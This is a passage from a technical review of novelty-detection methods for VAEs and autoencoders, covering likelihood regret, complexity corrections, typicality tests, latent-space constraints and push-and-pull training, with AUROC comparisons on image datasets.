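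Correcting the score by subtracting the PNG size can fail when the unseen images are more complex than the known ones. Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs. The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.982, but the correction reduced it to 0.524. The photographs had larger files, so subtracting the file size removed most of the difference that made them detectable.

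### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret specifically for VAEs. It measures how much the model's score for one image improves when the encoder adapts to that image. For each test image, the program:

1. estimates the log-likelihood with the trained encoder and decoder, using the importance-weighted formula;
2. makes a temporary copy of the encoder and freezes the decoder;
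3. adjusts the copy for 100 gradient steps to raise the ELBO of this image alone;
4. estimates the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder;
5. subtracts the first estimate from the second, and discards the copy.

A large difference means the trained encoder gave the image a poor code. Suppose the estimates for a new image of the digit 4 are −105 before adjustment and −102 after, and those for a shoe are −90 and −70. The shoe ranks as more normal by plain likelihood, but its regret is 20, compared with only 3 for the digit.

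The derivation of the ELBO helps to explain why regret avoids the bias towards simple images. For any code distribution $q$,

$$\text{ELBO}(x; q) = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

If $q_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's distribution and $\hat q$ the best one that the optimisation finds, the difference between their ELBOs is

$$\text{regret}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{enc}}\,\Vert\,p(z \mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat q\,\Vert\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

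The log-likelihood cancels because the decoder and prior have not changed, so regret measures the encoder's error rather than how probable the image is. The score depends on the estimates being imperfect, because with enough sampled codes both importance-weighted estimates would approach the same log-likelihood and the regret of every image would approach zero.

Freezing the decoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues optimised the encoder and decoder together, the AUROC for clothing against digits fell from 0.988 to 0.124. A decoder optimised on a single image can learn to reproduce almost anything, including new images of the known class. They also tried adjusting only the image's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for 300 steps, which worked slightly less well than adjusting the encoder.

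Regret's AUROC did not depend much on the KL weight. For photographs against house numbers, it was between 0.835 and 0.873 at weights from 0.1 to 10. It fell from 0.875 to 0.790 when the networks had four times as many channels. Xiao and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, which makes the encoder less accurate on new images of the known class and so raises their regret.

The main drawback is the extra computation time. Xiao and colleagues report that it is less than 0.3 seconds per image, but Liu and Zeng scored only 1.2 images per second with regret, about 220 times slower than with likelihood.

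Choi and colleagues developed a faster relative called ROSE. It estimates how much the model's weights would change if the test image joined the training data. The program calculates the gradient $g$ of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the weights of one layer, then computes

$$S(x) = g^\top F^{-1} g,$$

where $F$ is the average of $g g^\top$ over known images. A gradient gets a high score if it is large in directions where known images have small gradients. The program standardises the scores of the layers using known data and takes the highest. ROSE needs only one backward pass per image and handled about 110 images per second, compared with 2.5 for regret on the same hardware. For the team's standard VAE trained on CIFAR-10, its lowest AUROC was 0.526, against LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes.

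### The 2020 comparison

Xiao and colleagues compared regret with the earlier corrections on VAEs. The table gives the AUROCs for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 known and 5,000 unseen images in each test. The latent distance score, in the last column, is an image's reconstruction error plus the distance between its code and the average training code.

| Unseen images | Likelihood | Regret | File size (PNG) | Background ratio | Latent distance |
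|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.027 |
| Clothing | 0.074 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.807 | 0.183 |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.527 |
| CelebA faces | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.576 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Constant colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

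Regret was the only score whose AUROC never fell below 0.69. The file-size correction was slightly better on house numbers but ranked random noise as more normal than photographs in 97 percent of pairs. With clothing as the known class, regret had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on all seven unseen datasets.

Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that regret performs well without any failure case is too generous for scenes and faces, which are the closest of the seven datasets to CIFAR-10 in texture. For faces, regret has an AUROC of 0.714. Under the Gaussian approximation used earlier for miss rates, it would miss about 80 percent of them at a false rejection rate of 5 percent.

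### Why corrections for flows can fail on VAEs

The background ratio and file-size correction worked well on Glow and PixelCNN, but Xiao and colleagues give two reasons why they do worse on VAEs. The background ratio depends on how well each model predicts individual pixels, but a VAE passes the whole image through a short code, which smooths out the details on which the two models should differ. The file-size correction depends on large differences in likelihood, and a VAE's likelihoods lie closer together than a flow's. If a noise image's file is much larger than a photograph's, the difference in size can outweigh the difference in likelihood.

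The second explanation is plausible, but the published figures contain a probable error. They give the average for noise under the CIFAR-10 VAE as 5.98 bits per colour value. Each value in the noise is equally likely to be any of 256 levels, so its entropy is 8 bits, and no model can have a lower average. The number makes sense in nats, since 5.98 nats are 8.63 bits. If the other figures for this VAE are also in nats, its gap between photographs and house numbers is 0.71 bits instead of 0.49, which is still only about half of Glow's 1.40.

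The error could also have affected the file-size score. If the team subtracted bits from nats, the correction was 44 percent too strong, which would greatly lower the score of noise. In consistent units, noise would score at most about 0.63 bits per value. An average photograph would score lower than noise, as it should, if its PNG file took more than 5.3 bits per value. Two later teams also found that the correction failed on noise, but both closely followed Xiao and colleagues' set-up, so they could have made the same mistake.

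The corrections are not fully reliable on flows either. Xiao and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, and the file-size correction separated these images from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of only 0.518. Choi and colleagues tested the background ratio on a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.479 against house numbers and 0.002 against digits. Flows have no bottleneck, so a bottleneck can't be the cause of these failures.

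### Adding distance in latent space

The score in the last column of the table comes from Denouden and colleagues. It targets unseen inputs that the model reconstructs accurately even though their codes lie far from those of the training data, like the point (100, 100) in the linear example. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations a code is from the average training code and allows for correlations between its entries:

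$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(\mu(x) - m)^\top C^{-1} (\mu(x) - m)}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the image's code, and $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the training codes. The joint score adds this distance to the reconstruction error $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \frac{D_M(x)}{s_D} + \frac{\ell(x, \hat x)}{s_\ell}$$

The divisors are the standard deviations of the two quantities on held-out images from known classes, so neither quantity dominates just because of its units. Choosing the divisors requires no images from unseen classes, and the extra computation is negligible.

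Denouden and colleagues tested the joint score with each MNIST digit in turn as the known class and the other digits as unseen. They used plain autoencoders and chose the code length that worked best for reconstruction error on each digit. The joint score improved the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. With 4 as the known digit, the AUROC rose from 0.932 to 0.960, and with 3 from 0.861 to 0.912. With 5, it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The average AUROC over all digits rose only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.928.

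The joint score's bigger advantage is that it depends less on code length. With 2 as the known digit, its AUROC stayed between 0.918 and 0.938 as the code grew from 4 to 64 numbers, while reconstruction error's dropped by about 0.2. This helps an engineer who can't measure which length is best. But at 798 numbers, the joint score was worse than reconstruction error with either 0 or 2 as the known digit.

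The model for 5s had a code of only two numbers. Perera and Patel plotted the codes of 5s from another two-number autoencoder and found that they did not fit a compact circle. The Mahalanobis distance similarly assumes that known codes form a single elliptical cloud. If the codes of 5s form a crescent instead, their average lies in the hollow, and the code of an unseen digit can be closer to that average than the codes of most 5s are.

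Adding this distance probably helps a VAE less than a plain autoencoder because the KL term already pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the joint score reliably detected only noise when CIFAR-10 was the known dataset. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) reports a similar problem when only the codes are used. In a VAE trained on MNIST, the codes for images from other datasets had much the same range of likelihoods as the codes for digits, which made detection almost impossible.

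Perera and Patel distinguish four cases, depending on whether an unseen image's code lies inside or outside the known region and whether its reconstruction error is low or high. Even a good joint score can catch only three of them and misses images with a code inside the known region and a low error. Examples include the nonsensical mixtures of known digits that some autoencoders reconstruct well.

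### Disagreement among models

Another correction trains several VAEs from different random starting weights and penalises disagreement among them. Hyunsun Choi, Jang and Alemi based it on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). As a novelty score, it is

$$S_{\text{WAIC}}(x) = -\operatorname{mean}_m\big[\log p_m(x)\big] + \operatorname{var}_m\big[\log p_m(x)\big],$$

where $m$ runs over the models. All of them have learned the known class, so they should agree on a new 4, while their behaviour on a shoe may depend on chance. Suppose five models give a 4 log-likelihoods of −98, −99, −100, −101 and −102. The mean is −100 and the variance is 2, so the score is 102. If they give a shoe −70, −75, −80, −85 and −90, the score is 80 + 50 = 130, and the shoe ranks as more novel despite its higher average likelihood.

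The correction fails when all the models make the same mistake, as Nalisnick and colleagues' five Glow models did, because the variance is then small. For example, log-likelihoods of −78, −79, −80, −81 and −82 would give the shoe a score of only 82.

The score also depends on the unit of likelihood. Converting nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08, which can reverse the ranking of two images. With VAEs, random error in each likelihood estimate adds variance. Choi and colleagues state that the method performs poorly on VAEs, but neither they nor Xiao and colleagues included it in their comparisons. Training and scoring with five models takes about five times as much computation as using one.

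### Typicality tests

The typicality test can also score a single input, by how far its likelihood is from the average:

$$S_{\text{typ}}(x) = \big|-\log p(x) - \hat H\big|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of known images. It needs one extra subtraction per image. Bomatter and colleagues tested this version on their flow in 2026:

| Known images | Unseen images | Likelihood | Typicality |
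|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |

Typicality helps when the likelihoods of unseen classes are consistently too high. It fails on faces because their likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and vary less, so a typical face has a likelihood closer to the CIFAR-10 average than many CIFAR-10 photographs do. It also slightly worsens results where plain likelihood already works.

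Density of states estimation (DoSE) extends the typicality test to several statistics. It estimates how each statistic is distributed over known images and gives a high novelty score to an image with rare values. For the flow, the statistics were the likelihood and the two terms that add up to it. The AUROC was 0.802 against house numbers and 0.432 against faces, only slightly better than the typicality test. An engineer could use a VAE's reconstruction and KL terms in the same way.

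Bomatter and colleagues then replaced the likelihood with a test of the code. Their flow turns a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels into 3,072 numbers, which for a known image should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The score measures whether the numbers have the right distribution and whether they contain regular patterns. Its AUROC was 0.946 against images of house numbers and 0.671 against faces. The test needs many numbers from each image, so it would have little data in a VAE whose code has only 16.

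### Comparing the layers of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes. In a model with three, $z_1$ mainly carries local detail such as the edges of a stroke, and $z_3$ carries more general features. Havtorn and colleagues used this structure to address the problem that a model can describe unseen classes well through their low-level details. Their score is the difference between two ELBOs:

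$$S_k(x) = \text{ELBO}(x) - \text{ELBO}^{>k}(x)$$

For the first ELBO, the encoder supplies the codes of every layer. For the second, it supplies only the layers above $k$, and the model samples the lower codes from its prior, given the upper ones. The difference shows how much the description of the image depends on its low-level codes. The upper codes of a 4 should be enough for the model to generate a similar 4, so the second ELBO falls only moderately. It falls much further if the image is a shoe and its upper codes lead the model to generate a 4, as they may.

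Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, studied how this score depends on the size of each layer. (One passage of their paper says that the model draws the higher codes from the prior, but a figure caption has it draw the lower ones, which fits the purpose of the score.) They fixed the total number of code entries and made each layer $r$ times as large as the one below:

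$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

Here $l_i$ is the size of layer $i$, $b$ is the total and $N$ is the number of layers. Of the four ratios tested, the best was 0.75 for clothing, 0.5 for MNIST digits and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. For digits, this meant layers of 18, 9 and 5 numbers. With a ratio of 0.1, the top layer for CIFAR-10 had only two numbers, and detection was poor. A larger top layer carried more information about the image but did not necessarily improve detection of unseen inputs, so maximising that information is not enough to find the best ratio.

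The team chose the ratios by their results on the unseen datasets, but for each known dataset, the same ratio was usually best for all the unseen datasets paired with it. An engineer might therefore be able to choose the ratio using unrelated images. In every test, the unseen images came from a different dataset than the known ones, so the results do not show whether the score can separate classes within one dataset, such as 4s and 9s.

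Computing the score takes at least one extra pass through the decoder. An engineer who already has an ordinary VAE would also have to train a new model, because the score compares layers of codes and an ordinary VAE has only one. The method fails if the top layers undergo posterior collapse.

### Error reduction, a borderline case

Liu and Zeng train a VAE to restore damaged images. They shrink each training image to a quarter of its width and height, enlarge it again without smoothing, and train the VAE to produce the original from this blocky version. The score compares the errors before and after restoration:

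$$S_{\text{ER}}(x) = -\Big[e(x, x_{\text{low}}) - e(x, \hat x) + \lambda\big(L(x) - L(x_{\text{low}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{\text{low}}$ is the blocky image, $\hat x$ is the VAE's output, $e$ is the error between two images, and $L$ is the PNG file size. The VAE should be good at restoring details typical of the known class, so a small improvement suggests an unseen class. Without the file-size term, an image from an unseen class that loses a lot of detail when shrunk could show a large improvement just because there was more to restore. The method gave its worst average results when $\lambda$ was zero.

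The method is a borderline case because the architecture and loss stay much the same but the training inputs change. Applying its score to an ordinary VAE without retraining gave an average AUROC of 0.523 over seven unseen datasets, compared with 0.886 for the full method. Retraining only the ordinary VAE's decoder gave 0.872.

With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, error reduction matched regret's average of 0.885 and processed 187 images per second, compared with 1.2 for regret. It did poorly on faces (0.621) and scenes (0.654). Its performance also depended on the kind of damage, and smoother enlargement reduced the average to 0.696. Liu and Zeng used the best settings for each kind of damage, but an engineer with only one class could not identify those settings in the same way.

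### Later tests on VAEs

Choi and colleagues, who proposed ROSE, and Liu and Zeng, who proposed error reduction, each repeated several of the 2020 tests with their own VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the AUROC of each team's own score.

| Unseen images | Tested by | Likelihood | Regret | File size | Background ratio | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Choi and colleagues | 0.081 | 0.953 | 0.910 | 0.050 | 0.907 |
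| House numbers | Liu and Zeng | 0.209 | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.732 | 0.954 |
| Faces | Choi and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.682 | 0.588 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| Faces | Liu and Zeng | 0.676 | 0.738 | 0.310 | 0.404 | 0.621 |
| Scenes | Choi and colleagues | 0.595 | 0.513 | 0.660 | 0.593 | 0.526 |
| Scenes | Liu and Zeng | 0.833 | 0.606 | 0.348 | 0.508 | 0.654 |
| Noise | Choi and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.172 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
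| Noise | Liu and Zeng | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.042 | 0.851 | 1.000 |

Three teams got inconsistent results from the background ratio, with AUROCs of 0.265, 0.050 and 0.732 on the same pair of datasets. Regret again did well on house numbers in both later tests, but plain likelihood beat it on scenes in both. Regret also did worse than likelihood when Liu and Zeng trained on faces at 128 by 128 pixels and tested on four sets of nature, scene and texture photographs, with an average AUROC of 0.877 against 0.952. A correction can therefore make detection worse when the original score already works.

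Results on faces also depend on how the images are resized. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images. Enlarging had blurred the known images, and the detector had responded to the blur.

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds little direct evidence about how these corrections perform on ordinary VAEs. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) still lists regret and likelihood ratios among methods that can outperform reconstruction error, but cites earlier papers for this. Bomatter and colleagues' new tests used a flow, and Williamson and colleagues tested only hierarchical VAEs.

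### When both classes come from one dataset

None of the comparisons above of regret, file size or background models uses a model trained on one class and tested on the others in the same dataset. Results would probably be weaker in that setting. A 9 has similar strokes, background and file size to a 4, so correcting for complexity would mainly help with plainer digits such as 1s. Regret is high only if the encoder gives an image a poor code. If the encoder for 4s already gives a 9 nearly the best code available, regret will be low even though the decoder reproduces the 9 convincingly.

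Denouden and colleagues' joint score helped within MNIST, but they tested plain autoencoders. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) provide the closest evidence on typicality in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used probabilistic circuits, which combine simple distributions through sums and products and give exact likelihoods. They trained each circuit on black-and-white images of one digit, reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and tested it on every other digit with a target false rejection rate of 5 percent.

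| Images per batch | Unseen batches rejected, likelihood | Unseen batches rejected, typicality | Known batches rejected, likelihood | Known batches rejected, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8% | 62.4% | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 94.4% | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 47.8% | 57.4% |

On single images, typicality caught more unseen digits than likelihood but still missed over a third. Larger batches made detection easier but also produced many more false rejections, because small errors in the model become noticeable when the test averages over many images. The thresholds did not account for those errors because the team had set them on samples from the circuit, not on real held-out digits. On single records from five tables, typicality caught only 11.9 percent of unseen classes.

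Testing regret in the same way would be easy. At 2.5 images per second, scoring all 10,000 MNIST test images takes about 67 minutes, so repeating this with each of the ten digits as the known class would take about 11 hours, plus training time.

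## Constraining the model to reconstruct only its own class

A corrected score can only use what the trained model provides. If a VAE reconstructs a 9 from an unseen class well and gives it a latent code typical of the known class, correcting the score does little to help reject it. Several teams have therefore changed the architecture or the training, still using only images of the known class.

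Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, states the aim as a condition. If $R(x)$ is the model's reconstruction of an image $x$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of valid known-class images, then

$$R(x) = x \iff x \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Ordinary training enforces only half of this condition, that the model return valid 4s unchanged. It doesn't enforce the other half, that the model not reproduce anything else. Bauer notes that short codes don't ensure this, and neither do penalties on how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input.

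### A memory of stored prototypes

*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019) places a memory between the encoder and the decoder. It holds a set of learned codes $m_1, \dots, m_N$ that come to represent typical known-class images during training. The encoder's own code never reaches the decoder. It serves only to look up similar stored codes, and the decoder receives a weighted average of them:

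$$\tilde z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, m_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

Only a few of the weights are above zero. A detector of 4s should then build every output from stored 4s, so its reconstruction of a shoe should look like a 4.

The memory limits extrapolation because a weighted average of the stored codes cannot lie outside the region they span. Suppose the stored codes in the earlier linear example stand for the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The network can return nothing beyond (3, 3), so the squared error of (100, 100) is at least 18,818 instead of 0. But the memory still allows interpolation, and equal weights on the codes for an open 4 and a closed 4 may decode to a meaningless mixture. Limiting each average to a few codes doesn't prevent this, because two are enough.

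In Yamaç and colleagues' comparison, the memory autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.952 on MNIST and 0.585 on CIFAR-10, no real improvement on the VAE. Like the VAE, it did worse than chance when the known class was automobiles, horses or trucks. MemGAN, a later version that combines a memory with adversarial training, reached 0.965 on MNIST and 0.653 on CIFAR-10. *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (2020), which introduced MemGAN, says that the theoretical reasons why a memory helps are still unclear.

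### A density model over the codes

A latent density model leaves the codes unrestricted but learns which ones are common, so that the score can penalise rare ones. A VAE's prior already does this crudely, with the same Gaussian for every known class. Abati and colleagues' detector learns the density from the data. A second network predicts each entry of the code from the entries before it,

$$\log p(z) = \sum_j \log p(z_j \mid z_1, \dots, z_{j-1}),$$

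and the novelty score combines the reconstruction error with $-\log p(z)$. Compared with the same model's reconstruction error alone, the combined score raised the average AUROC by only 0.026 on MNIST, to 0.975, and by 0.038 on CIFAR-10, to 0.641. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* criticises the method as heavy and sensitive to the choice of architecture.

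Other latent density models have less consistent results. GPND, by Pidhorskyi and colleagues, beat an ordinary autoencoder on MNIST (0.932 against 0.899) but not on clothing (0.901 against 0.908), according to a table in Perera and colleagues' OCGAN paper. DAGMM, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to the codes, averaged only 0.518 on clothing and 0.544 on CIFAR-10 in Yamaç and colleagues' tables. Like the joint score, all these models miss unseen images that have both a common code and a low error.

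### Making every code decode to the known class

Perera and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 8s and found that interpolating between the codes of two 8s produced some images that looked like 1s. If the encoder places a real 1 among these interpolated codes, the network reconstructs it well. They designed OCGAN to make every possible code decode to an 8, so that a 1 would come back as an 8 and have a large reconstruction error.

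OCGAN starts from a denoising autoencoder, which receives an image with added noise and learns to return the clean original. It then adds four things:

1. A tanh function at the end of the encoder keeps every code entry between −1 and 1, so all codes lie in a cube.
2. A latent discriminator learns to tell the codes of real 8s from random points in the cube. The encoder trains to fool it, which spreads the 8s over the whole cube.
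3. A visual discriminator learns to tell real 8s from images decoded from random points. The decoder trains to fool it, so random points should produce convincing 8s.
4. A classifier looks for bad codes that random sampling misses. Starting from random codes, the program takes five gradient steps towards images that the classifier considers foreign to the known class. The decoder then trains on those codes as well.

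With encoder $g$, decoder $f$ and noise $n$, the autoencoder minimises

$$10\,\lVert x - f(g(x+n)) \rVert^2 + \ell_{\text{latent}} + \ell_{\text{visual}},$$

where the last two terms are small when the autoencoder fools the two discriminators.

On MNIST, the average AUROC was 0.957 for the autoencoder alone, 0.959 with the latent discriminator, 0.971 with both discriminators and 0.975 with the classifier too. The latent discriminator, which works much like a VAE's KL term in pushing the codes towards a fixed distribution, raised the AUROC by only 0.002. Most of the improvement came from checking the images decoded from the codes, which an ordinary VAE does not do.

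The choice of network seems to have mattered more than any of these constraints. Perera and colleagues list another denoising autoencoder that scored 0.877 on MNIST. Their own scored 0.080 higher before they constrained it, and all the constraints together added another 0.018.

On CIFAR-10, OCGAN averaged 0.657. It was better than guessing on every class, including automobiles (0.531) and trucks (0.554), while the VAE scored 0.386 on both. It was worse than the VAE on birds and deer. Perera and colleagues also subtracted the known class's average image from every training and test image, a step that the baselines from other papers probably lacked. They did not repeat the component-by-component test on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed there.

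Sampling cannot check a whole cube if the code has many entries. A shorter code would be easier to check, but Perera and colleagues point out that it would lose detail. A known class made up of separate groups also poses a mathematical problem. The decoder is continuous and the cube is in one piece, so the set of images the decoder produces must be in one piece too. If the known class were clothing, some codes between trousers and sneakers would have to decode to something that is neither.

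### Compact codes without tanh

The tanh function can also worsen reconstructions of the known class. It flattens out for large inputs, so an encoder that computes 3 for one image and 5 for another gives them codes of 0.995 and 0.9999. Because these codes are so close, the decoder cannot easily distinguish the two images and reconstructs both less accurately.

The detector in *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction* removes the tanh and relies on the latent discriminator to keep known-class codes inside the cube. Nothing forces the codes of unseen classes to stay there, but the team expects a deep encoder to put them there because it is bad at distinguishing unseen classes from the known one. Plots of the codes support this. Two more loss terms help preserve reconstruction quality. One compares each image with its reconstruction at several layers of the visual discriminator. For the other,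 the detector decodes a random code $z$, encodes the result and penalises its distance from $z$, $\lVert z - g(f(z)) \rVert$, so that different codes remain distinguishable.

The detector's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.741, well above OCGAN's, but the team's own tests suggest that the compact codes are not the main reason:

| Training | Pixel error | Feature distance | Feature angle |
|---|---|---|---|
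| With tanh, no extra terms | 0.632 | 0.662 | 0.680 |
| Without tanh, no extra terms | 0.632 | 0.685 | 0.708 |
| With the multi-layer term | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.727 |
| With both terms | 0.635 | 0.712 | 0.741 |

The last two columns use features from a late layer of the visual discriminator to compare an image with its reconstruction. With pixel error as the score, all four models perform about equally, and removing the tanh makes no difference. Switching from pixel error to the angle between features raises the full model's AUROC by 0.106. The extra training terms help mainly because they improve those features.

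### Priors with several peaks

The obstacle of separate groups also affects a VAE whose prior has a single peak. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, address it by giving the prior several peaks:

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(z).$$

Each peak $p_k$ is a fixed distribution centred far from the others. Before training, the engineer assigns every image to a peak, using labels or a clustering algorithm. During training, the KL term measures the distance to the assigned peak only. At test time, the likelihood uses the whole mixture because the right peak is unknown.

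Kamoi and Kobayashi first trained flows on points from two separate clusters and scored points from the empty region between them. With one peak, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the known points and −4.87 for those in between, which is hardly a difference. With two peaks, it was −40.11 for the points in between.

They then trained VAEs on images of trousers and sneakers, using a prior with two peaks, at −75 and 75 along one code entry, each with a standard deviation of 1. A code halfway between the peaks is 75 standard deviations from each, so its log-density is about 2,800 nats lower than that of a code at a peak. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,648 with one peak to 2,822 with two, and the digits no longer had higher likelihoods than the clothing. Glow improved similarly.

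This penalty comes from the prior, so it helps a detector that scores inputs by the ELBO or likelihood. A detector that uses only squared error would not include it.

The result is less encouraging for a detector trained on one class. A VAE with a single peak gave digits a negative log-likelihood of 1,578 when trained only on sneakers and 1,977 when trained only on trousers. Both are far below 2,822, so simplifying the training data did not have the same effect as separating two groups. An engineer with only 4s could divide them into clusters, but there may be no clear gaps between them.

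The method also works less well on varied images. The improvement was smaller with four kinds of clothing. Single CIFAR-10 classes were too diverse, so Kamoi and Kobayashi divided two of them into four clusters each and trained on one cluster from each class. This lowered the likelihood of house-number images under the VAE but had a limited effect on Glow. They conclude that the method is hard to apply to complex data even when the groups are known in advance.

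### The normalised autoencoder

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, turn the reconstruction error itself into a probability density. Their normalised autoencoder treats the error $E(x)$ as an energy, a quantity that is low for likely inputs. Leaving out a scale factor, the density is

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the total probability equal one. This rules out the failure of the linear autoencoder, whose error is zero along an infinite line. Its $Z$ would be infinite, so it would not define a density.

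Training maximises the likelihood of the known class, which means minimising the average of $E(x) + \log Z$. The gradient of this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\nabla E(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\nabla E(x)\big].$$

The first term lowers the error on training images, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The second raises the error on negatives, which here are samples from the model's own density. These samples tend to come from areas of low error, so training finds inputs outside the class that the model reconstructs well and raises their error. Yoon and colleagues report that this significantly improves outlier detection, though they built the model from an autoencoder rather than a VAE.

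Small blind spots can remain. If one holds a thousandth of the total probability, removing it improves the log-likelihood of each 4 by only about 0.001 nats, and only one negative in a thousand will come from it. A detector could still accept every image that falls in that blind spot. Normalisation also doesn't guarantee the right ranking, since Glow's density is exactly normalised and still ranks digits above clothing.

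### Push-and-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues use altered copies of known-class images to teach the model what it should not reproduce. Suppose $x$ is a 4 and $\tilde x$ is a copy with a few patches moved and rotated. Let $d$ be the ordinary distance between two images and $\delta = d(\tilde x, x)$ the size of the alteration. The push-and-pull loss is

$$L_{\text{PP}} = d\big(R(\tilde x), x\big) + \max\big\{0,\ \alpha\delta - d\big(R(\tilde x), \tilde x\big)\big\}.$$

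The first term pulls the output towards the clean 4, and the second pushes it away from the altered copy until the distance between them reaches the margin $\alpha\delta$, which grows with the size of the alteration. The full training loss also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on unaltered images and, optionally, a sparsity penalty.

The table gives the push-and-pull loss for an alteration of size 10, when the output lies on the straight line through the altered and clean images:

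| Output | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the altered image | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Halfway to the clean image | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| The clean image | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| As far again beyond the clean image | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a margin of zero, the push term disappears and the model becomes a denoising autoencoder, or more generally a model that learns to undo alterations. With $\alpha = 1$, the best output is still the clean image, but the loss for copying the alteration doubles. With $\alpha = 2$, the loss is the same whether the model restores the clean image or overshoots it, so the model's accuracy depends on the reconstruction error on unaltered images.

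The best margins were nevertheless above 1:

| Known class from | Plain autoencoder | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.713 | 0.712 |

This is probably because real reconstructions are imperfect. A blurry output can already be farther from the altered image than the clean image is, in which case a margin of 1 has no effect. Above a margin of 2 or 3, the push term is active for most training images and its gradient no longer depends on the margin, so the results level off.

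On MNIST, learning to undo the alterations produces most of the improvement without any push, whereas on CIFAR-10 the push produces most of it.

The method guarantees a minimum reconstruction error only for the altered images sampled in training. If the push term for such an image is at most $\varepsilon$, the definition of the loss implies that its reconstruction error is at least $\alpha\delta - \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the size of the alteration. With $\delta = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the error is at least 8. For a model trained on 4s, the guarantee does not cover 9s unless some of the altered 4s resemble them.

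Bauer also trains a model to restore damaged images, without a push term or a bottleneck. The damage is made of texture patches from a separate image collection, so the method uses data from outside the known class. It suits scratches and other local defects. A 9 differs from a 4 mainly by a curved stroke at the top, which looks nothing like pasted texture, so a model trained on 4s may not learn to remove it.

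### A second stage in latent space

Yamaç and colleagues then apply the same training to the codes. They freeze the trained encoder $g$ and decoder $f$ and train a new encoder and decoder, which together form a function $R_2$, to reconstruct the codes of known images while correcting altered codes. The complete reconstruction is

$$\hat x = f\big(R_2(g(x))\big),$$

and the novelty score is still the distance between $\hat x$ and $x$. The second stage is aimed at images like the unseen 1s that escape the first. It turned many of them into 7s, which raised their error.

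The controlled test treats the digits 4, 5 and 7 as known and the other seven as unseen. Apart from the reproduced baseline, which has a code of two numbers, every model has a first-stage code of nine numbers:

| Model | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced baseline | 0.866 | 0.693 |
| Larger code | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Larger code, second stage without push-and-pull | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Denoising | 0.895 | 0.783 |
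| Push-and-pull, one stage | 0.897 | 0.792 |
| Push-and-pull, two stages | 0.909 | 0.798 |
| Two stages with sparsity | 0.928 | 0.808 |
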